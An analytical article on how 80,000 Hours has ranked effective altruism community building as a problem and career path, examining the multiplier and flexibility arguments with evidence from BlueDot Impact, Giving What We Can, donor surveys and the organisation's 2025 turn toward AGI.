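# 80,000 Hours' ranking of effective altruism community building as a priority career path

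## What 80,000 Hours ranks and where community building has stood

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free advice on doing good with a career. It is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded the organization, which publishes articles and a podcast, runs a job board and advises people one-to-one. By early 2026, it had reached over 10 million readers on its website and advised more than 7,500 people individually.

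80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism (EA), a project and community focused on using evidence and reason to help others as much as possible. People in the movement donate to charities they judge unusually effective, or take jobs on problems such as extreme poverty, factory farming and catastrophic pandemics. Some do community building, which includes running university groups, organising conferences and advising newcomers on careers. For more than a decade, 80,000 Hours has recommended community building as one of the best uses of a career. It is usually contrasted with direct work, which means working on a problem itself, such as through research or policy.

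### The two lists and who orders them

80,000 Hours publishes a list of problems and a list of careers. It assesses how pressing each problem is in an article called a problem profile, and describes each career and gives its verdict in a career review. In notes to its 2018 annual review, 80,000 Hours defined its "priority areas" as the global problems it most prioritised solving, and its "priority paths" as the roles it most prioritised filling within those areas. Community building appeared on both lists, as a problem called "building effective altruism" and as a career in organisations that do this work. The claim that 80,000 Hours ranks community building highly can therefore refer to its ranking as a problem or as a career, and the two rankings have not always changed together.

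Three factors go into a problem's place. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to it, and 80,000 Hours counts only resources that people commit with the intention of solving the problem, having found it impractical to measure help that comes by accident. Solvability began as a qualitative score. 80,000 Hours later redefined it as the share of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve: perhaps 10 to 100% where progress is easy, and 1% where it is slow. The factors then multiply, roughly like this:

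good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra person)

The percentages cancel, leaving the amount of good one more person would do, which is what someone choosing a career wants to know. One more person adds 1% to a field of 100 people and 0.01% to a field of 10,000. If scale and solvability are equal, that person does 100 times as much good in the smaller field.

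In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Arden Koehler, the website director at 80,000 Hours, described how the order was decided. The organisation had only two research staff at the time. Koehler surveyed staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings, discussed the results internally and then, as "point person" for both lists, decided how to combine them. She used no vote or formula, and expected her own views to have an outsized influence. 80,000 Hours does not publish the surveys. It had also dropped the numerical scores of its earlier lists, because its views were not based on the rough estimates behind them and the scores made the results look more precise than they were.

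Two features of this process matter for community building. Koehler started from the previous list and adjusted it, so an item that began near the top would tend to stay there until somebody found a reason to move it. Many of the people 80,000 Hours consulted also came from the movement. One forum reader pointed out that all six advisers it named publicly had close ties to EA. Koehler answered that it had many more advisers, but agreed that people who share the organisation's values are more eager to work with it. Finding advisers this way is understandable, but it makes their advice less reliable on whether their own community deserves more recruits.

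### The early scores

80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* is an early attempt to compare causes numerically. 80,000 Hours scored eleven causes from one to five on importance, tractability and uncrowdedness, its names at the time for scale, solvability and neglectedness. The page is undated but is probably from 2013 or 2014, because it refers to GiveWell Labs, a project that the charity evaluator GiveWell renamed in August 2014.

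"Promoting effective altruism" scored 5 for importance, 4 for tractability and 5 for uncrowdedness, as did prioritisation research, which tries to work out which causes and interventions do the most good. Global catastrophic risks, which then included artificial intelligence as one of several speculative technologies, came next with 4, 2 and 5. Global health scored 2, 5 and 3. The case for promoting EA was that it acted as "a flexible multiplier" because it brought in more people and money than direct work would, and those people could move to better causes as researchers discovered them.

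80,000 Hours described the scores as informed guesses and warned that they did not correspond to any scale. The ranking also did not follow the total scores. Research policy and infrastructure, with 9.5, ranked above global health and ending factory farming, which each totaled 10.

80,000 Hours also changed its assumptions one at a time and wrote out the list that someone with different views might arrive at. The resulting lists are more informative than the marks.

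| Changed assumption | Place of promoting EA | Cause in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Future generations count for less | 1st | Promoting EA |
| The long-run future may well be bad | 2nd | Prioritisation research |
| Faster technological or economic progress may not be good | 2nd | Prioritisation research |
| More scepticism about finding unusually good interventions | 1st | Promoting EA |
| More weight on common sense | 2nd | Global health |
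| Less weight on common sense | 2nd | Prioritisation research |
| More aversion to risk | 1st | Promoting EA |
| Scepticism, less concern for the long run and more common sense, all together | 4th | Global health |

No other cause held up as well. 80,000 Hours' explanation was that a cause penalized on one factor can still rank highly if it does well on the other two, and that it takes several disagreements at once to change the ranking much, as in the bottom row.

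The exercise was a weaker test of promoting EA than it looks, though. 80,000 Hours named the assumptions particular to this cause, which were that effective methods of advocacy would continue to exist and that an effectiveness-minded approach is significantly better than what people already do. But it gave no alternative list for readers who doubt them, though those doubts would hurt this cause most. The scorers also had a stake in the answer. 80,000 Hours promoted EA, and so did the Centre for Effective Altruism, then its parent charity, whose strategy team helped to discuss the list. 80,000 Hours admitted this and replied that it had chosen the work because it thought the work a priority. That is a fair answer about the past, but 80,000 Hours saw a greater danger that, having committed itself, it might go on believing in the cause after the evidence had turned against it.

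In 2016 80,000 Hours published a new list of ten problems, scored so that two extra points meant a problem was ten times as promising. Risks from artificial intelligence scored highest and health in developing countries lowest, and the gap implied that AI risk was more than a thousand times as promising. Promoting EA was no longer tied for first place, but it was still one of three problems graded "recommended", along with AI risk and prioritisation research. The other seven were graded "sometimes recommended".

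80,000 Hours later dropped the scores but kept the grade. It first published its problem profile in March 2017 and updated it in July 2020. *Building effective altruism* is the profile's newer title, though most of the text still uses "promoting". 80,000 Hours rates the problem "Recommended", meaning that it is among the most pressing problems to work on. On solvability, 80,000 Hours guessed that doubling spending might bring the community about 10% of the way to its full potential, which is at the bottom of its range for problems where progress is easy. It was less sure about neglectedness than before. The early list had given the top mark for uncrowdedness, but the profile's overview says "moderately neglected" and a later heading says "Highly neglected". Although this was one of its strongest recommendations, 80,000 Hours labelled the profile's depth "shallow".

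### From a kind of employer to a priority path

80,000 Hours' career recommendation began as advice about which employers to choose. *Working at effective altruist organisations*, its career review describing the movement as of 2017, called such a job "one of the highest-impact things you can do with your career", provided the reader was a good fit for the position and believed in the movement's ideas.

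The category was broad, covering any nonprofit whose leaders identified with the EA community and aimed to do the most good on the basis of evidence and reason. The list included the Centre for Effective Altruism, but also GiveWell, animal welfare groups and institutes that study existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's whole future. An administrator at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk would have counted, even without recruiting or supporting anyone in the movement. The career ranking is therefore a poor measure of how highly 80,000 Hours valued community building in the narrow sense, because 80,000 Hours was also recommending direct work for employers it trusted.

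80,000 Hours published a list of ten priority paths in August 2018, in *The highest impact career paths our research has identified so far* (2018), and announced it on the forum the next month in *These are the world’s highest impact career paths according to our research*. "Work in effective altruist organisations" was listed fourth, after AI policy and strategy, AI safety technical research and grantmaking, and just ahead of operations management in organisations focused on EA and global catastrophic risks. 80,000 Hours introduced the ten as paths it was especially excited about and did not rank them against each other, so the list shows only that this path was in the top group.

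80,000 Hours measured its success by the career changes it caused, and scored each one at 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points. In the notes to its 2018 review, examples of 100-point changes included a management position at an EA nonprofit, a post as an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a career with a realistic prospect of earning over $1 million a year for donations. A junior role at an EA nonprofit was typically worth 10. 80,000 Hours had originally defined one point as equal to one additional typical member of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. By that definition, placing one manager at an EA nonprofit was worth about as much as persuading a hundred people to take the pledge.

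80,000 Hours later renamed the path "Help build the effective altruism community", replacing the employer in the title with the purpose of the work. The scope changed less than the name, as the review under the new title still recommended GiveWell and the research organisation Rethink Priorities among the places to work. In a 2023 Q&A post about its relationship with the movement, 80,000 Hours said it listed articles on building the community "high up" on its problem page and among its career reviews because it thought this work could be a high-impact career.

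In April 2024, the 80,000 Hours website menu listed "Helping build the effective altruism community" sixth of ten top career paths. In the menu's list of problems, "Building effective altruism" had moved to a separate heading, "Capacity building", where it came first. That heading sat between "Top areas to work on", such as AI and pandemics, and "Other promising areas", such as factory farming and global health. Readers could no longer tell from the menu whether 80,000 Hours thought an extra person would do more good building the movement or preventing a pandemic.

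### Off one list, lower on the other

In June 2025, two months after deciding to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do a wide range of tasks as well as people can), 80,000 Hours removed building EA from its problem list. It also removed global priorities research and improving institutional decision making. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that all three were "meta" problems, or approaches to solving other problems better, and that the organisation had always found it hard to rank them against the problems they were supposed to help with. 80,000 Hours removed them for clarity and simplicity but kept the articles online, and added that its own strategy was also a meta one.

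This reason is at least partly credible. Community building is valuable because it multiplies work on the next best cause, so it could never be scored independently of that cause. 80,000 Hours had in effect already acknowledged this in 2024 by using a separate heading. The removal is therefore poor evidence that 80,000 Hours had come to think less of community building.

The career list gives better evidence, because community building stayed on it but fell in rank. On its career reviews page in September 2025, 80,000 Hours placed community building eighth of eleven top paths, which it said it had ranked roughly by expected impact, with personal fit held equal. The order closely resembles that of the 2024 menu, except that grantmaking and work on AI safety in China had moved ahead of community building. 80,000 Hours cautioned that the best openings in a lower path often beat most of those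 in a higher one, so a drop of two places means little for someone considering a particular job. That month, 80,000 Hours' *Help build the effective altruism community* still described the work as "one of our priority paths" and offered interested readers one-on-one advice for that reason.

By 2026 the path had lost more ground:

- In March, the main problem list of 80,000 Hours ran from power-seeking AI, AI-enabled power grabs and pandemics down to global health and climate change, without building EA.
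- In April, the site menu of 80,000 Hours divided careers into "AI-focused career paths" and "Other top paths". Building the field of AI safety was in the AI group. Helping to build the EA community was fifth of nine among the others, after journalism, biorisk, founding an organisation and earning to give.
- By June, the path had a new name, "Effective altruism fieldbuilding", on 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths*. Fieldbuilding means recruiting, training and connecting people to work on a field. Six of the 24 paths on the page had the tag "Key bottleneck", among them AI safety fieldbuilding. The EA version did not.

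The June page lists the six tagged paths ahead of the other 18. The tag is the only judgement shown in the list, because the order within each group is alphabetical, apart from guides still to come, which 80,000 Hours put at the end. AI safety fieldbuilding is first on the page because it has the tag and comes first alphabetically among the six. EA fieldbuilding does not have the tag, and its place just after earning to give reflects alphabetical order rather than merit.

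The review itself has hardly changed. In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Effective altruism fieldbuilding* was still graded "Recommended", with the explanation that it may be the best way for someone well suited to have a social impact. The arguments and advice on fit were almost word for word the same as in September 2025, but a general offer of advice had replaced the sentence about priority paths. The old problem profile was also still graded "Recommended" in August 2026, more than a year after the problem was removed from the list. These grades are therefore weak evidence of current opinion. They show that 80,000 Hours has not withdrawn its endorsement, but the missing tag shows that it now most wants additional people elsewhere.

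### Joining the community and building it

80,000 Hours also publishes a career guide for newcomers, which has mostly discussed the community as a way for readers to improve their own prospects rather than as a career path. In the 2023 edition, *One of the most powerful ways to improve your career* urged readers to join a community of people in their own area, since membership brings hundreds of connections at once and people can achieve more together than apart. It suggested trying several communities and mentioned EA as one whose aims readers would probably share. Readers could follow this advice while working in another field, such as vaccine research.

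80,000 Hours did not make even this milder recommendation to all its readers. In the 2023 post about its ties to the movement, it said it felt more comfortable recommending some community that shared their aims than advising everyone to get involved in EA.

80,000 Hours gave less space to recommending community building as a job. In the same edition, *Which jobs help people the most?* (2023) listed "communications and community-building" as one of five types of high-impact career, without limiting it to EA. By May 2025, the web version of that chapter called the corresponding category just "communicating ideas".

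The 2026 edition moved further towards AI. 80,000 Hours put the web guide online in March, and Penguin scheduled the book for May. In *I'm publishing a book*, Todd described a full update of the guide he had written ten years earlier, with three new chapters. According to 80,000 Hours, the additions covered the most valuable skills for an AI future, the most pressing AI risks and how to make career decisions. The chapter on problems, *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, opens with a summary of how the organisation's focus moved from global poverty to factory farming, future generations, pandemics and then AI. The summary does not include promoting EA, which shared first place on the list of about 2014.

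Even so, the guide has done a good deal to build the community. The first edition, self-published in 2016 or 2017, had about 60,000 readers. 80,000 Hours says the guide has encouraged hundreds of people to take the Giving What We Can pledge and is one of the biggest entry points into effective altruism.

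## The argument that recruiting others multiplies your impact

In its problem profile on building effective altruism, 80,000 Hours compares pledging 10% of your income to effective charities with making the same pledge and also persuading a friend to make it. The second option does about twice as much good, and 80,000 Hours concludes that for any high-impact action it is "always even more effective" to get more people to take it. As 80,000 Hours acknowledges, this multiplier effect applies to any problem that people can recruit for, so it does not by itself favour effective altruism over a single cause.

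The example leaves out the main drawback of recruiting as a job. A donor who talks a friend into pledging gives up almost nothing, but someone who takes a job running courses gives up the research or policy work they would otherwise have done. Asya Bergal, who makes grants for this kind of work at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety, gave a fairer version of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum. You can spend a little time on direct work, or spend the same time getting an equally talented friend into direct work for life. Bergal called this the "naive" case and wrote that it depends on how good your own direct work would have been and how easily you can convince people as talented as you are. It also matters whether the friend would have come anyway, how long they stay and what the recruiting costs.

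These conditions fit into a rough formula:

careers gained per recruiter = people reached × change in their probability of joining × relative value × retention

- **People reached** is the number of people one recruiter deals with over a career. Colleagues who work on the same people have to divide the credit.
- **Change in probability** is the chance that such a person joins the field, minus the chance if the recruiter had never reached them. For someone already set on joining it is close to zero, however grateful they are.
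- **Relative value** is how much good a recruit's work adds, compared with the direct work the recruiter gave up. It should exclude whatever good the recruit would have done in another career.
- **Retention** is the share of a full career that the recruit spends in the field.

Recruiting beats direct work if the result is more than one career, though the threshold is somewhat higher once you count the direct work that the recruiter's budget could have funded. Suppose a recruiter reaches 1,000 people and raises each one's chance of joining by one percentage point. If the recruits are half as valuable as the recruiter and stay for half a career, the result is 2.5 careers. If the increase is 0.2 points instead, the result is half a career, and the recruiter would have done more good through direct work. Telling those two effects apart would take a large controlled trial, and none of the evaluations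 below had a control group.

Relative value can also be negative, since recruits sometimes do harm. Bergal gave the example of Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement donor whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. She still judged the overall effect of such work to be very positive.

### BlueDot Impact's alumni

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 career review by 80,000 Hours, uses BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, as its main worked example. BlueDot had a team of seven and had reached more than 7,000 people, nearly 1,000 of whom had full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours reasoned that if the courses made each of those workers only about 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot was responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers.

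The 10% applies only to people who ended up in the field. Spread over all 7,000, it is an increase of about 1.4 percentage points. The table shows the results for smaller effects, first counting each recruit as a full career, then assuming recruits are half as valuable as the staff and stay half as long.

| Assumed effect on the 1,000 | Careers added | Per staff member | Per staff member, after both discounts |
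|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| 2.8% | 28 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 10 | 1.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.7% | 7 | 1.0 | 0.25 |

So the break-even effect is 0.7% on the generous assumptions and 2.8% on the harsher ones. If the 10% figure is even roughly right, the actual effect exceeds both by a fair margin.

Some evidence supports this argument. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* traced the 342 people offered places on the organisation's 2022 course. At the start, 18 were working on AI safety, and by 2024, 123 were. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to enter the field when they applied, and BlueDot claimed only to have sped them up or made them more effective. The other 20, or 16% of the 123, had expressed no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believed that most of them would not be in the field without the course. At roughly £440 per student, the course cost about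 £7,500 for each of those 20 careers.

However, BlueDot made these judgements itself, from application forms, online profiles and a survey of alumni. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and some people with no plans to work on AI at the start of that year would have changed their minds anyway. BlueDot could have followed the 108 of its 450 applicants whom it turned down. They would have been a useful comparison group, though an imperfect one, since they were presumably weaker candidates.

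The figure of 1,000 is also doubtful. BlueDot Impact's 2025 *Course portfolio vision* counted "around 1,000" graduates in high-impact jobs after courses on technical AI safety, AI policy and biosecurity. 80,000 Hours put the entire AI safety field at "over a thousand" people in 2025, and BlueDot's alumni are unlikely to make up most of it. If the true number in AI safety is 500, every figure in the table halves.

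80,000 Hours acknowledged in a footnote that it had left out alumni who will join or leave the field later, and the contributions of course facilitators. It also left out:

- **Other labour.** Former staff helped to produce the alumni. BlueDot also hired paid teaching fellows to lead five to ten groups each, and over 100 local groups used its curricula, according to BlueDot Impact's *Who we are*.
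- **Money.** Open Philanthropy alone recommended about $5 million over two years in *BlueDot Impact general support (2024)*. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, that would pay for 33 years of research.
- **Shared credit.** Kairos, which supports university groups and runs a research mentorship programme, has identified around 80 people who took full-time AI safety roles after its programmes. Some may be BlueDot alumni too. One man in Bergal's post had co-organised a university group, taken an early AI safety course and attended a workshop before he came to co-lead the research fellowship MATS. Each of those programmes could count him in full.

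The comparison omits a point in BlueDot's favour, which is that it counts 100 whole careers against seven people who have given only a few years each. A team of seven over four years uses 28 staff-years, less than a single 40-year career. But this advantage depends on BlueDot having created careers. If it brought each of those 100 people into the field two years early, the gain is 200 years of work for 28 staff-years, or about seven to one. With a 1% effect, the gain is 20 years for the same 28, a net loss.

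BlueDot has since grown, so the calculation needs redoing. By late 2026, BlueDot Impact's *About us* page listed 20 staff, over 10,000 people trained, $71 million raised and plans to reach 50 staff within a year.

### Donations moved by Giving What We Can

Donations are easier to count than career changes, and Giving What We Can has the longest record. According to 80,000 Hours, by 2014 its members had given effective charities more than $6 for every $1 the organisation had spent. *Building an Effective Altruism Community*, an article on the movement's introductory website, described $6 as a lower bound and gave a less conservative estimate of up to $104.

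Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation*, written by Aidan Whitfield and published in June 2025, also gives a best guess of $6 per $1. This measure differs from the 2014 one because it estimates the donations that Giving What We Can caused, including future ones. By the same measure, the ratio was 30 in 2020–2022. New pledges then came in about 40% more slowly, and annual costs rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level. Those two changes alone would reduce the ratio to about 7. Giving What We Can attributed part of the higher costs to its separation from its parent charity, and part to deliberate investment in growth that had diminishing returns.

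Giving What We Can estimates that the average person who pledges 10% of their income will donate $100,000 before retirement. After it discounts for donations that come late, go to less effective charities or would have happened anyway, about $15,000 remains. Retention is a large part of the problem, since only about 30% of pledgers still record donations after five years. Some of the others may be giving without reporting it, but surveys of them found little evidence that most were.

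With that discount, pledging and persuading a friend to pledge would do about 1.15 times as much good as pledging alone, rather than twice as much. The discount is too harsh here, because some of it also applies to your own donations, and a friend may have more influence than an organisation. Even at 1.15, persuading the friend is worth doing because it takes so little effort, but the gain would have to be much larger to justify spending a whole career persuading people.

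*Giving multiplier of Giving What We Can*, an outside analysis on the forum, modelled the decline in pledgers' giving differently and reached very similar results, which supports the retention estimate. The analysis kept the rest of Giving What We Can's spreadsheet, so it does not test how much people would have given without the pledge.

### Asking people how they got here

In 2023, Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies, staff at safety and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list the four most important influences on their career path, without giving them options to choose from.

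Sixty percent of respondents named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. They named university groups most often (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the EA Global and EAGx conferences (12%). Eleven percent named Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Five people named the online AGI Safety Fundamentals course, which later became BlueDot's, even though it was still new and many respondents had presumably chosen their path before it existed.

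Respondents were not prompted, which is a strength because people tend to tick whatever a form offers them. The results make it hard to believe that career choices are too chaotic for anyone to influence, the doubt Bergal wanted to answer. But the survey covers only people who joined the field or came close. The 82 who named a university group might have come from 400 members or from 20,000, which would imply very different changes in probability. Respondents also cannot know what they would have done without the group. Someone already worried about AI might have entered the field by another route a year later, and would still honestly list the group.

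The survey also doesn't show whether the organisers would have done more good as researchers. Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work and relies on her own and her colleagues' judgement. When she joined Coefficient Giving in 2021, she split her time between grants for technical safety and grants for building capacity, and came to think the capacity-building grants were several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. She now thinks technical opportunities look significantly better than they did then, though she still considers capacity building badly underrated. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the safety research group Redwood Research, told her it was "very unclear" whether Redwood's approach or that of MATS, which trains new researchers, had done more for technical safety research, though he thought MATS was at least competitive.

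### 80,000 Hours' counts of changed plans

80,000 Hours began measuring its own multiplier early. Its *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* (2014) counted 107 people who had changed their career plans. Costs up to December 2013 were £147,000, or about £1,400 per person.

By November 2017, 80,000 Hours had counted 3,216 plan changes, according to its *Annual review December 2017* (2017). A change counted when someone said they had switched plans because of 80,000 Hours and expected to do more good as a result. Half of the changes were rated 0.1, the lowest rating, and only 100 were rated 10, then the highest. The 2017 table lists just 21 changes up to the end of 2013, so the definition or the records must have changed since the count of 107.

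80,000 Hours tried several ways of comparing this with what it had put in. If each of the 100 top-rated changes redirected 30 years of work, 80,000 Hours had influenced 3,000 years of work, or 158 times its staff's working time. If each change only brought a person into their new path two years sooner, the ratio was 11. 80,000 Hours estimated that 40% of that year's top-rated changes had started to have an impact. Many of the people who had made the other changes were still studying or applying to graduate programmes.

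80,000 Hours also valued the changes in "donor dollars", the amount its donors would have had to give to their next best option to do as much good. The total was $55.8 million, or 29 times its financial costs. The ratio fell to 9.6 when 80,000 Hours added the value of what its staff could have done elsewhere to the costs, a step it says most charities of this kind do not take. One person accounted for $20 million of the total, or 36%, with a plausible range from $700,000 to $60 million. Without that person, the ratio is about 6. For two others in the top ten, the range extended below zero. The valuations drew heavily on a survey of about 30 leaders in the movement, so a reader who disagrees with those leaders about which jobs matter has little reason to accept the total.

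The figures since then are harder to turn into a multiplier. In its latest full review, covering 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours gave no total for plan changes. It reported 24 placements in which its 491 candidate searches had made some difference, and 142 people who had found a job or another opportunity, such as a volunteer project, through its job board in 2024. Its *Half-year update* on late 2025 reports about 181 more job-board placements, based on a survey of 91 organisations. None of these figures show who would otherwise have filled the openings, or how much worse those people would have been.

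80,000 Hours' financial costs reached $10.4 million in 2024, over five times what it had spent in total up to 2017. It may have better evidence than it has published. When a forum reader asked how cost-effective its extra spending was, 80,000 Hours replied that much of its data contained personal details or came from analyses it could not share.

80,000 Hours' experience with advertising shows why the number of people reached is a poor guide to impact. It spent $4.8 million on online ads and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, and its newsletter list doubled between 2022 and 2024. In 2025, an internal analysis found that the ads were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted, and the organization cut its annual marketing budget from about $3 million to $1 million.

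### How much depends on the ceiling

The problem profile instead starts from what the community might eventually achieve. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible that effective altruism could one day cause $10–100 billion a year to go to much more effective projects. It estimated the annual benefit at 100–1,000 million quality-adjusted life years (years of life in full health). Both ends of the range work out at $100 per healthy year, so both ranges are the same guess in different units. Organisations building the community had combined budgets of about $25 million, half of it GiveWell's.

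80,000 Hours guesses in its profile that doubling that budget would achieve 10% of the potential. If so, an extra $25 million a year would produce 10–100 million healthy years annually, at $0.25 to $2.50 each. The best health programme in the same profile, HIV education for high-risk groups, costs about $37 per healthy year, so community building would be 15 to 150 times as cost-effective.

Nearly all of that advantage comes from the ceiling. With the budget and the 10% held fixed, the multiplier changes in direct proportion to it:

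| Money the community might eventually redirect each year | Redirected per extra $1 spent |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | $400 |
| $10 billion | $40 |
| $1.5 billion | $6 |
| $250 million | $1 |

To match Giving What We Can's latest ratio, the ceiling would have to be $1.5 billion a year, well below the bottom of 80,000 Hours' range. The 10% is a guess too, and if the right figure is 1%, every number in the second column falls tenfold. 80,000 Hours called the estimates "extremely rough and uncertain". They help explain why its staff were excited about a small movement, but they are not independent evidence for the multiplier, because the assumed ceiling largely determines the result.

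### Self-interest and infinite regress

An obvious objection, as with the early scores, is that 80,000 Hours is recommending its own line of work. *Building an Effective Altruism Community* replies, more carefully than 80,000 Hours did then, that people who want power and people who sincerely believe in their work would both recommend funding themselves, so the recommendation alone does not distinguish between them. That is correct, but it also means the recommendation is not evidence, and the case has to rest on the data.

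Most of the data also comes from interested parties. Giving What We Can evaluated itself, BlueDot judged which of its alumni it had changed, and Coefficient Giving asked about programmes it funds, including 80,000 Hours. These organisations do publish unwelcome results, such as the fall from 30 to 6 and the disappointing ads. Bias is therefore more likely to come from assumptions that nobody can check, such as BlueDot's 10% or the $10–100 billion ceiling, than from concealment.

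Another objection is that if everyone recruits, nobody does the work. The article answers that the argument for recruiting holds only on the margin, so community building deserves more people while few are doing it, but at some point it will not. This is a good answer. If 100 people all do direct work and the first to switch to recruiting brings in five others, the group gains four workers. Later recruiters find fewer people who are both willing and able, and people should stop switching when the next recruiter would bring in less than the equivalent of one worker. Recruits who become recruiters add nothing until someone they bring in, directly or through others, does direct work. Of the 50 top-rated plan changes that 80,000 Hours recorded in 2017, nine were people taking jobs at effective altruist organisations, some of whom would have gone on to recruit.

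AI safety is probably some way from that point. Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 researchers in 2026 and only about 300 people for all other roles.

But if the answer depends on marginal returns, the averages these organisations usually publish are the wrong numbers to use. In *GWWC's 2020–2022 impact evaluation (executive summary)*, Giving What We Can expected the return on an extra dollar to be considerably lower than its average. Counting staff time, 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that its average ratio was 9.6 and its marginal ratio, based on recent work that it could expand, was 2.6.

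## The argument from flexibility and the turn to AI

80,000 Hours also argues for building effective altruism because we don't know which problems will be most pressing in the future or how best to solve them. Anyone who commits to one problem today is therefore likely to have picked the wrong one, whereas a community whose members are willing to switch keeps the choice open. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Giving What We Can, which promotes the most effective charities, whatever those turn out to be. Its members' future donations should therefore respond, "at least in part", to new evidence.

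The multiplier argument works for any cause, so it doesn't favor recruiting for EA over recruiting for a single cause. The flexibility argument adds that recruiting for EA also multiplies work on problems that nobody has identified yet. Recruiting for EA beats recruiting for the best cause known today only if priorities change, members switch to the new ones, and building the community is a better way to prepare for future problems than alternatives such as saving money.

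### Do priorities change, and do people follow?

80,000 Hours changed its priorities several times in its early years, but it has ranked AI risk first since 2016. The longer AI risk stays first, the harder it is to argue that whatever priority you choose today is likely to be wrong.

There is better evidence that members change causes. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019* found that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards reducing catastrophic risks and improving the long-term future. So nearly a quarter of all respondents had moved away from global poverty, though the movement was less than ten years old.

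But the survey missed people who had left the movement altogether, and those who reported a change of focus may have changed only their opinion, not their job. Someone with a decade in vaccine research cannot redirect that experience the way a donor can redirect a monthly payment. Much of the change was also towards the long-term future, so it doesn't show that people who have since specialised in AI would leave it for something else. The trend has continued. According to *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes that respondents have prioritised more highly since 2022.

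### Other ways to stay flexible

In its profile, 80,000 Hours listed some alternatives to community building: saving money to donate later, doing more research on global priorities, and working on something that would help in many possible futures, such as better collective decision-making. It thought many people were already working on democracy and international cooperation, but otherwise suggested that readers go by personal fit. It did not estimate whether any of these alternatives would do better than community building.

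The obvious alternative to community building is saving money. People can lose interest in doing good, and most Giving What We Can pledgers stop recording donations within five years, whereas savings don't carry that risk. But money is only useful if there is someone good to fund. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, expected the rising value of AI companies to give hundreds of people very substantial sums to donate, totalling billions of dollars, and thought labour was more of a bottleneck. That favours people over savings for now. He also expected organisations to be able to buy more and more of their labour from AI systems, which would shift the balance back towards money.

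Direct work can also build a reserve. *Building an Effective Altruism Community* says that people who work on concrete problems learn skills they can use elsewhere, and that this work helps keep a community focused on helping others. From outside, a group that mostly accumulates skills and influence can look much like one doing so for selfish reasons. How useful this reserve is depends on how well the skills transfer, which the article leaves open.

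### Alice and Bob

The same article describes another benefit of flexibility, for people who disagree about which problem is most pressing. In its example, Alice thinks it is poverty and Bob thinks it is animal welfare. Each believes that a donation to EA community building helps their own cause about 60% as much as a direct donation would.

Suppose they have $100 each, and neither sees any value in the other's cause. If both give directly, each gets $100 of value. If both fund community building, the community receives $200, which each values at 60%, or $120. The table shows what all four outcomes are worth to each person, in equivalent dollars given directly to their own cause.

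| | Bob funds community building | Bob funds animal welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice funds community building** | Alice 120, Bob 120 | Alice 60, Bob 160 |
| **Alice funds poverty** | Alice 160, Bob 60 | Alice 100, Bob 100 |

Both gain by cooperating, but each would do even better by giving directly while the other funds the community. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so they need an agreement they can trust. They would gain from cooperating even if they cared about each other's causes. If each values a dollar given to the other's cause at 20 cents, giving directly is worth $120 to each and cooperating is worth $144, still 20% more.

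With two donors, cooperation is worthwhile only if the figure is above 50%. If the community shifted its focus to a third cause and the 60% fell to 45%, Alice and Bob would each get $90 from cooperating and should go back to giving directly. So a community that wants support from people with different priorities must stay useful to all of them, which is harder once its main organisations focus on a single problem.

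### When one problem dominates

The main exception, which 80,000 Hours stated in its profile, is that working directly on one problem may be better than promoting EA in general if you think that problem is much more pressing than the others and will remain so. You would not have to give up the multiplier, since you can recruit people for that problem alone.

A simple model shows how confident you would need to be. A career spent on the most pressing problem counts as 1, and a career on any other problem counts as *w*, which is less than 1. AI is the most pressing problem today, but there is a probability *q* that another will overtake it soon enough to matter. Someone recruited for AI safety stays in AI, while someone recruited for EA has a probability *s* of working on whichever problem is most pressing.

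value of an AI safety recruit = (1 − *q*) + *qw*

value of an EA recruit = *s* + (1 − *s*)*w*

The EA recruit is worth more if *q* is greater than 1 − *s*. If half of EA recruits would work on the top problem, the chance that another problem overtakes AI has to exceed 50%. If 80% would, it only has to exceed 20%. The value of *w* affects how much more one recruit is worth than the other, but not which one is worth more.

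In the 2019 survey, 41% of respondents chose the long-term future when asked to pick one broad area, which covers more than AI. At that share, the chance of AI being overtaken would have to be about 60%. The share is probably higher now, which lowers the threshold, but some AI safety recruits would also switch if the evidence changed, which raises it. The model assumes that both kinds of recruit are equally talented and equally easy to find, and a large difference in either could matter more than the rest of the model.

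### The 2025 decision

In spring 2025, 80,000 Hours adopted a position close to its own exception. It explained why in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. Staff thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. Governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AI, so more people could still influence them. 80,000 Hours also had too few writers and researchers to cover AI safety well, and wanted to do that first.

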